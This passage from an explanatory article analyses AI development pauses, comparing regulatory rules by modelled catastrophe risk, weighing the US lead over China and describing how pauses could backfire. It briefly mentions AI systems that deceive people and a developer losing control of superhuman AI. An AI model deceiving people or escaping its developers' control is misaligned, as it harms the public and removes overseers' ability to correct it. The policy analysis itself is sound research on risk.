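All these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured this. Gan treats the well-run cap in the AI Futures Project's example as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for that pause to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

The next table applies his formula to pauses of different lengths at the start of the stretch. Computing power stays constant during each pause, and safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share.

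| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a six-week pause | Risk after a one-year pause | Risk after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 71% | 40% | 18% |
| Half as much | 73% | 57% | 41% |
| A quarter as much | 74% | 67% | 58% |
| A tenth as much | 75% | 72% | 69% |
| None | 75% | 76% | 76% |

Amodei's extra year or two would thus make a very large difference in the top row and hardly any in the bottom two. He is optimistic partly because he sees current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI helping with the research. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, a pause would have to last about four and a half years to reduce the risk to 40 percent, much longer than one country's lead allows.

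Low productivity also changes which kind of rule works best. Each rule in the following table delays development by at most a year, and the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Risk if safety research is as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
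| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

The cap that the AI Futures Project prefers does surprisingly badly. Gan assumes that companies carry on as usual until they reach the cap and then slow down just enough to stay under it, so they spend many months close to the most dangerous level. If the risk stayed at the limit for 30 months, it would add up to 77 percent. But a company could keep to the same cap by doing a year of safety research first, which leaves a risk of 2 percent in the earlier table. The problem is less the cap than waiting to act until it is reached, so a regulator would need to limit total risk or require companies to start safety work early.

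If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points and the rule on older models raises it by 17, because companies spend longer with dangerous systems and learn nothing from the extra time. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and companies then get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. That benefit disappears if going faster makes each step riskier.

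A regulator therefore needs evidence about how productive safety research is before promising anything. If the research might be only half as productive as assumed, no rule can guarantee both this cap and a delay of at most a year. If the evidence rules out productivity below the assumed level, the plan with the smallest loss reduces customers' five-year value by 4.1 percent.

### What the company pauses cost

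The company pauses that Business Standard reported, including Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, are much shorter than the proposed slowdown of a year or two. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of what its pause cost. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

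Even exact figures for a six-week pause would be a poor guide to the cost of a year's delay. A company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, and few customers will leave because a new one is six weeks late. The company may also have more chips when training resumes. If computing power doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late can use 17 percent more of it. But a year might be long enough for a competitor a few months behind to overtake the company, which six weeks is not.

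Costs also rise faster than the delay. In Gan's model, a company that spends 3.7 months entirely on safety and then follows its original schedule loses 1 percent of five-year customer value. If it spends 12 months, a little over three times as long, it loses almost five times as much.

The safety benefits of the company pauses are just as hard to extrapolate. By Gan's figures, a six-week pause would reduce a 75 percent risk to 71 percent, but only if it came when AI could already do all of a company's software engineering.

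### Losing the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would nevertheless need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered. It concludes that the United States can slow down alone for about a year at most.

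Amodei's second year would therefore need either an agreement with China or measures to hold it back. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures could make a slowdown safer for the United States, but the Global Times complained about them. They may gain time but also make an agreement less likely.

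The value of the lead depends on how careful the rival would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe from the leader's launch from 20 to 15 percent, and that a launch by the rival would carry a 30 percent risk. The delay then makes the world safer if it has less than a one-in-three chance of letting the rival launch first. If the rival is as careful as the leader, losing the lead doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe, though who ends up in control may still matter a great deal. Trump's slogan leaves out the possibility that whoever builds the AI first loses control of it and wins nothing.

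Gan's model cannot account for these possibilities because it treats the rival as a fixed deadline. In the model, a delay of 12 months is acceptable and one of 13 is not, but in reality the danger of losing the lead would grow gradually. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies could speed up again if China came close. That would protect the lead, but it might mean abandoning caution at the most dangerous stage. The group's better argument is that American companies cannot yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models, so a faster race might deliver superhuman AI to both countries at nearly the same time. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the lead could end up larger.

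### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause might never end, and much of the remaining danger comes from developers it doesn't cover. A rule that binds only American companies would not stop developers abroad, and one that exempts the armed forces might push research into military programmes. Military researchers could work in secret, without outside evaluators or published safety results, and their systems might be weapons. The AI Futures Project argues that foreign developers would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. That argument doesn't apply to a military programme with its own researchers and chips. The rule would have to cover such programmes from the start, but a government may be reluctant to inspect itself as strictly as it inspects companies.

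Another danger is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. After a year's pause in Gan's model, companies have four times the computing power and do research twice as fast. If they then divide that computing power as usual, they make 18 months of progress in about 11 months and finish only five months later than they would have without the pause. The public would have less time to react, and researchers less time to notice that something was going wrong. Even if companies had to use all their computing power for customers during the pause, they could still prepare data for later training runs and find more efficient ways to run their models.

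Regulators can prevent much of this jump by also limiting the speed of development after the pause. Gan's plans do this by allowing only as much capability research as the original schedule requires. The AI Futures Project worries more about an international agreement that lasts for years and then collapses, leaving huge amounts of unused computing power. It proposes letting each side destroy the other's AI hardware if the agreement breaks down. It considers this much less necessary for a short domestic pause.

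A pause can also come too early, as Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei argues that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. An early pause may also use up part of the lead that a country will need later, and it delays the arrival of dangerous AI more than it slows development once AI is dangerous.

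Waiting is risky because the right moment to slow down may be hard to recognise. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. But by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached this point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. The members disagree about whether aggressive slowing should begin now, and Gan's model cannot settle the question because it starts only once AI can do all of that engineering. They all favour trying a moderate slowdown immediately, for example by reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research, so that regulators learn how to enforce a stricter one.
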